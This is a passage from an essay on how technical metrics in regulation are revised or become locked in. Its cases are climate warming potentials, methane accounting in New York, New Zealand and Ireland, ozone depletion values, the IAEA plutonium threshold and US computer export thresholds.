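Both halves of that sentence specify the 100-year horizon, so its update procedure can change only the values, not the horizon. The values do not update automatically, because the conference must first agree to adopt the figures in a new IPCC report. Gillenwater expects the UN to adopt new values as the IPCC releases them, but the text does not require it to.

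As in the 2022 decision, a country can report another metric, such as global temperature potential, only as a supplement. It must also disclose the values and the IPCC report they come from.

Other parts of the decision make it easier to change the metric. Paragraph 47 of the annex requires countries to report each gas separately, in units of mass. Anyone with those figures can recalculate the totals in a different metric, so a switch would not destroy the historical record. The decision also requires the UN's scientific advisory body to review the reporting rules by 2028. Tanaka and colleagues think this review could allow the parties to change the metric if they wanted to. That seems procedurally right, since a later decision can replace an earlier one, whereas Kyoto would have required an amendment.

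The existing values still apply if delegates fail to agree on new ones. When the parties to the UNFCCC adopted the 2007 values for industrialised countries, they kept them in force "until a further decision".

### Scientists and diplomats waiting for each other

In a 2009 article (its opening is reprinted by Beef Central), Shine called for a "retrial" of the GWP. He asked how a method that the IPCC had offered with such caveats in 1990 had become part of a major environmental law. He also asked whether there had been an "inadvertent consensus", in which the IPCC and policymakers each "perceived that the other was content with the concept", so neither pressed for a full assessment of the alternatives.

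The documents fit this account quite well up to about 2015. Shine's later slides record that the IPCC's first three reports pursued no alternative metric and the fourth discussed GTP without giving values. In effect, the scientists were waiting for a policy goal. According to the fourth report, nobody had yet settled which time horizon to use for judging dangerous climate change, and until somebody did, the mismatch in temperatures neither invalidated the GWP nor showed how to replace it.

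Diplomats were waiting for scientists to assess the alternatives to the 100-year global warming potential (GWP). The UN's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA) took up common metrics in 2009. In 2011, according to the UNFCCC, it acknowledged that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that the 100-year version had limitations for short-lived gases. It also noted that the IPCC's assessment was still under way, and put the subject on the following year's agenda.

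The explanation is less convincing after 2015, when the Paris Agreement set a temperature goal. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants* that the IPCC's fifth report had recommended no metric. The report had also stressed that the choice depends on the aim of the policy. When delegates kept GWP100 in 2018, they named its main rival in the same paragraph of their decision, so they knew they were choosing between metrics.

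Since then, SBSTA has mostly postponed the talks. It had already agreed in 2016 to shelve its assessment of metrics for the Kyoto Protocol unless the parties began to consider a third round of Kyoto targets. It delayed its separate discussion under the climate convention to wait for the Paris rules, resumed it in 2019 and reached no conclusion that year. In November 2022, when the parties updated the values, SBSTA put off further discussion until its June 2027 session. The IPCC presented its newest findings at a workshop in 2023.

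That timetable included no negotiation on metrics in 2025 or 2026. The agenda in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026), on the June session in Bonn, has two methodological items, on a data interface and on aviation and shipping fuel. Delegates at that session looked forward to agreement on a timeline for the IPCC's seventh assessment report, but in October governments meeting in Ethiopia failed for the sixth time to agree on one, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports. Delegates who return to metrics in 2027 will therefore probably have no values newer than those from 2021.

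Criticism continues outside the talks. *How Much Spaghetti Equals a Chicken?* (Bonasia, 2026) reports on researchers who want governments to make methane cuts a separate priority alongside carbon dioxide, because they think CO2-equivalence misses important points.

### How much of this is lock-in?

Whether the 100-year global warming potential (GWP100) has a better alternative depends on the purpose. For predicting temperature, separate limits for long-lived and short-lived gases or a metric tied to the date of peak temperature would work better. For keeping the cost of climate policy down over the next few decades, Tanaka and colleagues found GWP100 close to the best available. Separate limits would also rule out trading one gas for another.

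Switching metrics would require little new data, since countries already report each gas by mass, but it would require a good deal of renegotiation over targets and trading rules. Any country could probably hold up a change at a conference that works by consensus. The published history contains many deferrals but doesn't identify a country that blocked a replacement, so a veto is a possible explanation for the metric's survival, with little direct evidence.

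GWP100 also has no obvious beneficiary defending it. Countries with large herds or gas fields report lower totals under GWP100 than they would under GWP20, but their totals would be far lower still under GTP100. Beef Central, a news site for the beef industry, collects papers against GWP100. The metric may have lasted partly because two opposing camps would each rather keep it than accept the other's preferred alternative.

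Lock-in explains only part of the GWP's persistence. Its values are updated late mostly because the procedure is slow, and the metric itself has lasted largely because its critics never agreed on a successor. The 100-year horizon is the best candidate for lock-in, because nobody has found a scientific reason for it and existing targets make it hard to change, but so far it has done modest economic harm. On the path that stabilises at 2 °C, Tanaka and colleagues found that the most cost-effective value for methane rises above 28 after 2040 and later settles near the 50-year GWP. If governments are still using a 100-year horizon then, the case for lock-in will be much stronger.

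## What happened when governments changed how they count methane

The Paris rules set the metric countries use in their reports to the UN, but a government can use a different one in its own laws. New York State switched from GWP100 to GWP20 in 2019 and back in 2026. New Zealand and Ireland kept GWP100 in their accounts, but both debated targets based on whether a country's methane emissions are rising or falling. Only New York's 2019 switch made a climate law stricter.

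### New York's return to GWP100

New York's 2019 climate act required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% below by 2050. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) explains that the legislature also chose an unusually strict way of counting those emissions. The act counted a tonne of methane as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide and included emissions from producing and transporting the fossil fuels that New York imports, even when those emissions happened in another state.

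On 26 May 2026 New York amended the act as part of its budget. The state now measures methane's warming effect over 100 years and no longer counts out-of-state emissions from imported fuels. A tonne of methane that leaks inside New York therefore counts as about 28 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, down from 84, and a tonne that leaks from a Pennsylvania well supplying New York counts as zero, also down from 84.

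State figures for 2023 show the approximate effect. The UN method in the table differs slightly from New York's new one, which still counts emissions from imported electricity.

| | Method in the 2019 act | UN method |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2023, million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 354 | 191 |
| Reduction since 1990 | 14.8% | 24% |

Part of the 46% drop in the total comes from leaving out emissions from imported fuels rather than from the new time horizon. A lower total does little by itself to weaken a percentage target, because the 1990 baseline shrinks too. The second row matters more because it shows that, by the UN method, New York is about nine percentage points further along without having prevented any extra emissions. Officials will probably also have to recalculate the limits the state set in tonnes. The old limit for 2030 was 246 million tonnes, and the state's 2023 emissions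 are already well below that by the UN method.

The same bill loosened the targets. The state's environmental department must now write regulations by the end of 2028 for a 60% cut in emissions by 2040, but only as far as is feasible and cost-effective. The 2050 target did not change, but Columbia Law School doubts that any legal mechanism still requires statewide emissions to fall before 2050.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, argued that following the original law closely would raise household costs. A law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *New York’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*, quotes her calling the amendments a "necessity". The department had missed a 2024 deadline for its regulations, and Hochul had shelved the emissions-trading programme it had prepared. She was also under pressure from a court, where a judge in October 2025 ordered the department to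 issue the regulations by February or ask the legislature for relief. The state appealed, and the amendments passed two days before the appeal hearing.

Democrats in both chambers resisted for almost two months before giving way, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap* (2026). Republicans had wanted weaker climate goals for years. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental groups opposed the changes, as did Anna Kelles, a state Assembly member and climate scientist. Deborah Glick, who chairs the Assembly's environmental committee, warned that the new methane accounting could do harm but voted for the bill because it funded renewable energy. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 11 and the Assembly 109 to 34. It also covered car insurance, utility profits and social media, so the votes are weak evidence of how many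 legislators preferred GWP100.

The 100-year horizon is defensible, since Tanaka and colleagues found that GWP20 made climate policy more expensive on every path they modelled. But a legislature that wanted only a better metric could have raised its percentage targets to require the same physical cuts as before, whereas New York kept one target and relaxed the other.

### How GWP* works

Suppose a herd of cattle emits 1 tonne of methane every year. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air, so the amount from the herd builds up to about 12 tonnes. From then on, as much methane breaks down each year as the herd emits, so the amount stays level and the herd adds little further warming. But steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding to the warming.

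GWP100 doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives a tonne of methane the same value whether it comes from a new herd or one that has been there for a century. Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and several colleagues developed GWP\* to account for it. *Demonstrating GWP\** (Lynch, Cain and colleagues, 2020) sets out the derivation. A permanent increase of 1 tonne a year in methane emissions warms the planet about as much as a single large release of carbon dioxide, which the paper puts at 1 × GWP100 × 100 years. With a GWP100 of 28, that is 2,800 tonnes, or 140 tonnes a year when spread over 20 years.

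Even a constant source causes some further warming, because the climate takes a long time to adjust fully to past increases. The formula therefore gives a weight of 0.75 to the change in emissions over 20 years and 0.25 to current emissions:

CO2 warming-equivalent = GWP100 × [0.75 × 100 × (E_now − E_20 years ago) ÷ 20 + 0.25 × E_now]

= GWP100 × (4 × E_now − 3.75 × E_20 years ago)

E is the methane emitted in a year. In 2021 Matthew Smith, Michelle Cain and Allen raised both coefficients by about 13%:

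CO2 warming-equivalent = GWP100 × (4.53 × E_now − 4.25 × E_20 years ago)

For a herd that emits a constant 1 unit, this gives 28 × (4.53 − 4.25), or about 8, instead of 28. If the herd's emissions fall by 10% over 20 years, the result is 28 × (4.08 − 4.25), or about −5. The table also includes a much smaller, growing herd.

| Herd | Emissions 20 years ago | Emissions now | Counted with GWP100 | Counted with GWP* |
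|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Shrinking | 1 | 0.9 | 25 | −5 |
| Small but growing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 | 13 |

In findings quoted in a 2025 Carbon Brief article on GWP*, the IPCC said that GWP100 overstates the temperature effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years. The formula's factors, 3.6 and 4.5, fall within these ranges. The formula gives zero when emissions fall by about 6% over 20 years, or 3% a decade, the rate that researchers usually describe as causing "no additional warming".

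A result of −5 means that the herd's contribution to warming is shrinking, not that the herd removes anything from the air. The herd still emits 0.9 units a year and keeps the planet warmer than it would be without the herd. Likewise, "no additional warming" means no more warming than the herd already causes.

The small herd emits less than a quarter as much methane as the shrinking one, but its GWP* figure is far higher. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj told Carbon Brief that GWP* works well for the world as a whole. A single country's result, however, depends heavily on how much methane it was emitting at the start. Rogelj suggests that governments could avoid this unfairness by applying GWP* globally and then giving each country a methane budget based on its population.

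### New Zealand's lower target

New Zealand has a separate target for biogenic methane, which comes mostly from livestock, so it can set that target without converting methane into carbon dioxide equivalent. Its law required cuts from 2017 levels of 10% by 2030 and 24–47% by 2050. In late 2024 the country's Climate Change Commission advised raising the lower end of the 2050 range to 35%. The government had also asked an independent panel how large a cut "no additional warming" would require. According to Carbon Brief, the panel answered 14–15% by 2050, if the rest of the world followed a middling path that kept warming below 2 °C.

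In October 2025 New Zealand's government lowered its target range for methane cuts to 14–24%. Science Media Centre's *NZ's new targets to manage its methane emissions* reports that the government called a 47% cut "unrealistic" and warned of economic uncertainty, changes in land use and higher food production costs. It also ruled out a tax on agricultural methane.

Farming groups had pressed for this approach and commissioned a study from Oxford and Cranfield universities to support it. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Measuring methane emissions* objected that such an amendment would probably not meet the climate act's conditions for changing a target, such as a significant change in scientific understanding. Allen reviewed the panel's work for the government, and most of the concerns in his *Review of Shadbolt et al, Methane Science and Target Review* were about its atmospheric chemistry.

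Inside Climate News' *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math* reports that New Zealand used GWP* to set the target, but Carbon Brief found that the panel had used a similar concept without looking at GWP* specifically. Either way, the country still measures progress in tonnes of methane. The government lowered the target and defended the change with a different aim, to stop methane's warming from growing rather than to reduce it substantially.

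### Ireland's definition of neutrality

Ireland's climate law commits the country to a "climate neutral economy" by 2050 but does not clearly define the term. The EU takes it to mean net zero greenhouse gas emissions. In December 2024 Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council, which proposes the country's five-year carbon budgets, chose a different reading called temperature neutrality, under which Ireland becomes climate neutral when it stops adding to the rise in global temperatures. The council proposed a budget of 160 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2031–2035 and a provisional 120 million for 2036–2040.

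The council argued that its approach avoids relying too heavily on unproven technologies such as carbon capture, according to The Irish Times' *The difference between ‘net zero’ emissions and ‘temperature neutrality’* (2025). The budgets are still measured in ordinary GWP100 tonnes, and the temperature calculation affects only how large they can be.

That calculation needs a starting year, and the council chose 2021. *Basing Ireland's carbon budgets on temperature neutrality would undermine obligations* (Moriarty and Daly, 2025) notes that advice commissioned by the council called this "indefensibly late". Ireland's agricultural methane emissions have grown by about 13% since 1990, and a 2021 baseline includes that growth in the starting level.

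Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2025), in *National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy*, used a simple climate model to compare business as usual in Ireland with three alternatives: temperature neutrality, separate targets for methane and other gases, and net zero greenhouse gases by 2050. To isolate Ireland's share of warming, they ran the model with and without its emissions and took the difference.

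In a scenario with substantial global emission cuts, temperature neutrality did not last, and Ireland's contribution to warming started to rise again as early as 2056. Methane traps more heat per tonne when there is less of it in the air, so a constant Irish herd causes more warming as other countries cut their emissions. The cut needed for neutrality therefore depends on what other countries do, and Duffy calls it a "moving target". The date depends on the scenario, and the council had assumed even steeper global cuts. Moriarty and Daly, who also worked on the study, describe the later warming as small.

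The study also examined fairness. In 2020 Ireland's agricultural methane emissions per person were 6.3 times what the team considered an equal global share, and under temperature neutrality they would still be more than six times that share in 2050. Only 0.3% of the country's animal-based food exports go to poor countries with food shortages, although defenders of Irish farming often cite world food security. An equal share per person is a value judgement, though a fairly natural one.

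J. Wheatley defended temperature neutrality in a published comment, and Duffy, Doedens and colleagues responded in *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’* (2026). By their account, Wheatley argued that Ireland would cut methane by 41% under temperature neutrality, compared with 24% in a net-zero scenario for the EU. They replied that Ireland would still emit more than five times as much methane per person as the rest of the EU. They also argued that the calculation relies on deep cuts by other countries and does not hold if those countries adopt temperature neutrality too.

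EU law limits how much Ireland could gain from the change. It requires Ireland to cut emissions, measured by the standard method, by 42% between 2005 and 2030, and a national definition of neutrality does not change that requirement.

### What the scientists disagree about

In June 2025, before New Zealand's decision, 26 climate scientists published an open letter opposing its proposed targets. Drew Shindell, one of the signatories, told the Financial Times that judging future emissions only by how much they differ from today's can be an "accounting trick". In his view, this approach lets rich farmers keep their cows forever while penalising poor farmers in Africa who need larger herds to feed a growing population.

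Allen replied that governments, not scientists, must decide whether farmers should undo the warming their herds have already caused. He supports separate targets for methane and carbon dioxide, and called GWP100 "a dodgy speedometer" because it overstates the effect of constant emissions and responds slowly to changes. He later made a stronger argument to Carbon Brief, that people happily call a country climate-neutral once it stops emitting carbon dioxide, even though its past emissions are still warming the planet. He saw no reason to treat a herd whose methane falls by 3% a decade differently, since it has the same effect on temperature.

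The comparison is right about temperature, but it leaves out what each country could still do. If the herd shrank, much of its warming would fade within decades, unlike the warming from past carbon dioxide. A government that accepts "no additional warming" from methane therefore gives up an unusually quick way to cool the planet. It may have good reasons to do so, but they can't come from the formula.

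Forty-two scientists and other academics raised similar concerns in University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (21 May 2026). They urged Ireland to reject temperature neutrality, which they estimated would let it emit an extra 9 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2031–2035, or about 6% of the proposed budget. According to Agriland's *Scientists express ‘concern’ about ‘misuse of new approaches to methane’*, they accepted that the methods were "rooted in legitimate scientific methodologies" but objected to how governments and companies were using them. The Irish government was still considering the council's proposal at the time.

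The livestock industry has campaigned for GWP*. In 2020, sixteen industry groups from New Zealand and the UK urged the IPCC to use it, and two years later the head of the main US cattle lobby said his group was working with partners around the world to get it adopted. The industry has an interest in a method that gives low numbers to large, slowly shrinking herds. Frank Mitloehner, an air-quality researcher with livestock industry funding, defends GWP* by pointing out that it also gives very high numbers to growing herds.

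### Reopening the bargain

A climate target is an agreement about who has to cut emissions by how much, negotiated with a particular metric in mind. Rogelj warns that targets set under GWP100 "change meaning entirely" if a government simply applies another metric to them. He would rebuild the targets from scratch, but that means negotiating them again, which gives anyone who thought the old ones too strict a chance to seek weaker ones.

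A more accurate metric also doesn't settle how strict a target should be. A government that wanted rapid cooling could use GWP* too. If a herd's emissions fell by 30% over 20 years, they would count as about −30 under GWP* but still about 20 under GWP100, so GWP* makes a deep cut look more impressive. It also makes a shallow cut look sufficient to a government that only wants to avoid further warming, and New Zealand's government relied on that idea when it lowered its target.

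These cases are weak evidence that changing a metric causes a rule to become weaker. New York's legislators were willing to loosen their targets openly, so they might well have done so without changing how they count methane. New Zealand lowered its target without changing its unit. And New York's adoption of GWP20 in 2019 put more pressure on methane emitters than the standard metric would have, so legislators can also change a metric to make a rule stricter.

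## Ozone and nuclear safeguards: how two regimes revise their technical numbers

New York's legislature could rewrite its climate law in a budget bill. Changing a treaty is usually slower, because each government has to ratify the change and those that don't keep their old obligations. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for some changes, including changes to its metric. International nuclear inspections depend on a number that no treaty fixes. In principle that number should be even easier to revise, but it has stayed the same since the 1970s.

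### Ozone depletion potential

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Some do far more damage per kilogram than others, so the treaty compares them by their ozone depletion potential (ODP), the model for the global warming potential. OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme, defines it in words that amount to:

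ODP = ozone lost per kilogram of the substance ÷ ozone lost per kilogram of CFC-11

CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1. The treaty gives HCFC-22, a refrigerant used in air conditioners, a value of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 55 ODP-tonnes. Unlike the global warming potential, the ODP needs no time horizon, because it covers all the ozone that a release will ever destroy.

Governments report their production and trade in ordinary tonnes, and the treaty's secretariat converts the figures. Each group of similar chemicals has its own limit, so a country can't make up for extra fire-extinguisher gas by cutting CFCs.

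### Amendments and adjustments

Adding a new family of chemicals to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. Governments can change the rules for chemicals already on the list with just an adjustment, which, IISD notes, enters into force automatically.

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adjust the listed ozone-depleting potentials as well as the limits on production and consumption. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties may vote only if they can't reach consensus. The proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. The result binds every party, including those that voted against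 it. It takes effect six months after the UN sends out formal notice, unless the decision gives another date.

Suppose 120 developing countries and 40 other countries vote on a proposal. If all the developing countries and 15 of the others approve it, it gets 135 of the 160 votes but still fails, because 25 of the other 40 countries oppose it.

The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could together block a change. The London Amendment of 1990, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities.

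Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol are quick by treaty standards. Delegates in Vienna adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and most took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). By contrast, 22 of the treaty's 198 parties had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment ten years after governments adopted it in October 2016, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

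### What the parties changed

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Nearly all of the adjustments described here made the phase-out schedules stricter. The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels, and a large enough majority could have cancelled even that step. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop using these CFCs by 1996, except for a few essential uses.

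Methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how quickly the parties could return to a decision. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* contains the schedule for developed countries from 1995 and the one that replaced it in 1997:

| Cut from 1991 level | 1995 schedule | 1997 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2001 | 1999 |
| 50% | 2005 | 2001 |
| 70% | None | 2003 |
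| 100% | 2010 | 2005 |

In 1995 developing countries agreed only to freeze their use of methyl bromide from 2002, but two years later they agreed to end it by 2015. They also agreed in 1995 to stop using HCFCs by 2040, and in 2007 the parties sped up that phase-out.

The parties have used the same power to change an ODP at least once, in Vienna, where they lowered methyl bromide's value from 0.7 to 0.6, with effect from January 1997. But they left other values unchanged as scientific estimates changed. The table compares three of the treaty's values with estimates from four scientific assessments. The estimates from the first three assessments come from OzonAction's fact sheet, and those from the fourth come from Burkholder and Hodnebrog (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*.

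| Substance | Treaty | 1998 | 2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

The treaty's value for HCFC-22, 0.055, is about 45% higher than the latest estimate. The parties could have corrected it in 2016, when they replaced the whole table of HCFCs to add a column of warming potentials, but they left it unchanged.

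The error does less harm than its size suggests. It changes the baseline along with the current total, so it cancels out for a country that uses only HCFC-22, as with New York's percentage targets. It matters when a country can choose between chemicals. Suppose a country starts with 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 500 tonnes of HCFC-141b, a foam-blowing agent. With the treaty's values, that is 110 ODP-tonnes, and halving its HCFC-22 counts as a 25% cut. With the 2022 values, the same action would count as 21%. Once the limit reaches zero, the ODP no longer matters, because the country has to give up both chemicals.

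Updating the treaty's values with each new estimate would also have caused problems. OzonAction defends standard values as a way to avoid confusion and reporting errors, and notes that agreements to fund HCFC phase-outs in developing countries state their limits in ODP-tonnes. Methyl bromide's estimated ODP was 0.37 in the 1998 assessment and 0.66 in the 2010 one. Had the parties adopted these estimates, they would have cut the treaty's new figure of 0.6 by more than a third, then raised it above 0.6 after developed countries had mostly stopped using the chemical.

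### Kigali's fixed warming values

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many older refrigerants. They don't destroy ozone, so the ODP was no use for limiting them, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment therefore limits them in CO2-equivalent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists a GWP100 for each HFC, and governments have to use the listed values.

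Those values were already slightly out of date when delegates met in Kigali. The treaty counts HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, as 1,430 times its mass in carbon dioxide, the figure in the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC's next report had since lowered it to 1,300, according to OzonAction's *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants*. Delegates may have chosen the 2007 values to match the climate convention, under which industrialised countries had started using them the year before. But the Paris rules now use the later report, so a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a country's climate accounts and 1,430 in its accounts under the ozone treaty.

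Delegates provided a way to correct the numbers by adding global warming potentials to the list of things that the parties can adjust under Article 2(9), so new values wouldn't need another round of ratification. They also agreed that HCFCs with no warming value in the treaty would count as zero until the parties add one by adjustment. HCFC-133a is among them, although Burkholder and Hodnebrog give it a 100-year value of 378.

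The time horizon is probably harder to change. Article 2(9) allows adjustments to the potentials "specified" in the annexes, and those are 100-year potentials. A government that wanted 20-year values could argue that the switch would only adjust the numbers, but others could reply that the parties ratified a 100-year metric and would have to ratify a new one.

Mistakes in these values could matter for longer than mistakes in ODPs, because the HFC limits never reach zero. From 2036 developed countries may keep using HFCs at 15% of their starting level, and developing countries will eventually have allowances of 15% or 20%. Within its allowance, a country can give up one tonne of HFC-125, valued at 3,500, and use about five tonnes of HFC-32, valued at 675, instead. The values will therefore keep affecting which gases countries use.

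The most recent adjustment on the secretariat's list dates from 2018. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) records that it dealt with the production and consumption of HCFCs. When the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat's main reported results concerned funding, new technology for destroying the gases, and a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, and did not include new warming values.

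### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Its standard agreement with countries that have given up nuclear weapons requires timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, but doesn't say how much is significant. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that the agency gave the task of defining the amounts to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. The group proposed figures in 1977, after several years of work. For plutonium, the agency uses 8 kilograms.

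The figure is meant to approximate the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a weapon. It also guides how closely inspectors have to track a plant's material.

In August 1994, amid news reports of nuclear smuggling, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to the head of the IAEA arguing that the figure was too high. They repeated the argument in a 1995 paper. If they are right, inspectors could meet their official goal and still miss a dangerous loss.

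The agency seems to have partly agreed. Within a week of the letter, a Wall Street Journal headline reported that the IAEA said its plutonium threshold was too high. One of its deputy directors general answered Cochran and Paine in September, but the threshold did not change. Four years later Cochran was still calling the agency's definitions "technically incorrect" in a paper for the NRDC.

The advisory group gave a more general answer in 2004, when it reviewed the agency's inspection criteria. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* quotes the group's finding that the criteria were "basically sound". The group's priority was to extend "integrated safeguards", which combine routine inspections with wider information about a country's nuclear activities. The article objects that this could distract the agency from improving its basic accounting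 of nuclear material. Both positions are reasonable. Wider information may reveal a secret plant that no stock count would find, but it is a poor substitute for knowing whether material is missing from a declared plant.

### What a lower number would cost

The significant quantity is hard to change by itself because the experts set it together with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they can tolerate a false alarm.

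A grain merchant who worries about theft has a similar problem. Suppose her stock counts have a typical error of 2 tonnes (one standard deviation), and she investigates whenever more than 4 tonnes seem to be missing. She will catch a theft of 8 tonnes about 98% of the time, and about 2% of counts will cause a false alarm when nothing is missing. To catch a theft of 4 tonnes equally often, she would have to investigate whenever any grain seemed to be missing, which would cause a false alarm in half of the counts when nothing had been stolen. To catch it that often and keep false alarms at about 2%, she would have to halve her measurement error.

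If the IAEA lowered the significant quantity, it would likewise have to accept more false alarms, accept more missed losses or improve its measurements. Better measurements would take equipment and inspectors' time, which member states would have to pay for, and would interrupt plant operators more often. This gives governments a reason to leave the number alone, though it doesn't prove that cost stopped them from changing it. A higher figure also suits countries with large plutonium plants and makes the agency's goals easier to meet, but there is no clear evidence that those countries or the agency defended it for that reason.

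### Legal power and the will to use it

The ozone treaty's parties could have updated their metric whenever they met to tighten the schedules, but they mostly didn't, probably because they had little to gain. Ending the use of methyl bromide five years earlier did far more for the ozone layer than a more accurate ODP could have. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, keeping most of the old values looks more like a sensible way to save effort than lock-in. Governments that borrow the adjustment vote for AI rules may likewise use it to change thresholds but not the unit.

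The legal obstacle to revision is smaller for nuclear inspections than for ozone, and the evidence of lock-in is stronger. The agency's own advisers proposed the figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium and could propose another, yet it has lasted for almost fifty years, including more than thirty since Cochran and Paine's letter. How to judge the figure still depends on its purpose. As an estimate of how much plutonium is dangerous, it has drawn serious criticism and, by the Journal's account, doubts from the agency itself. As a target for inspectors with a limited budget, it may be a fair compromise, but the name "significant quantity" is then misleading because it suggests that anything less is insignificant.

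## Computer export controls: a compute threshold revised since the 1990s

The United States raised its threshold for exporting powerful computers almost a thousandfold in ten years, whereas the IAEA has kept its plutonium figure for almost fifty. The computer threshold is the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in AI law because it also used computing power as a proxy for danger, although it applied to hardware speed rather than training compute. Officials changed the number seven times between 1993 and 2002, but they kept the metric until 2006, long after they had lost confidence in it.

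### What the United States controlled

A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon or break a code. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, explains that a country with data from past nuclear tests needs fewer new tests if it has a fast computer, and that this also helps it hide its progress. During the Cold War, the Western allies agreed which technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. Since 1996 a looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has kept a common list of controlled technology by consensus, and each member decides for itself which exports to license.

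From 1991 the US Commerce Department rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was theoretical because manufacturers calculated it from a machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real task. They could therefore work it out in advance, as AI developers can with training compute.

In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in Tier 1, could buy any computer without a licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea, in Tier 4, could buy practically none. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table uses figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. From 1996 on, the table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in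 Tier 3.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new metric) |

From 1992 to 2002 the threshold doubled about once a year because ordinary computers were catching up with it. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 level many office computers would have needed an export licence.

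### A waiting period for Congress

After the 1996 threshold increase, computers reached China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998. President Clinton had twice threatened to veto the act but signed it in November 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

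Section 1211 of the act, found in the U.S. Code under *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*, wrote a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS into law. Anyone who wanted to export a faster computer to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, which passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Otherwise the sale could go ahead, and most did.

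The President could raise the level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, every significant military use for them, and the effect of those uses on national security. The wait was originally 180 days, and Congress cut it to 60 in October 2000. The act let the President set a new "composite theoretical performance level" but made no provision for a different metric, so a change of metric was left to Congress.

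The wait applied only to the notice level, and the President could raise the licensing level at once, so the two diverged. In August 2000 Clinton raised the licensing level to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but exporters still had to give notice of any sale above 12,500 MTOPS until 26 February 2001, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). By then Clinton had already announced the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, and the notice level rose to match it on 20 March, after only 22 days at 28,000.

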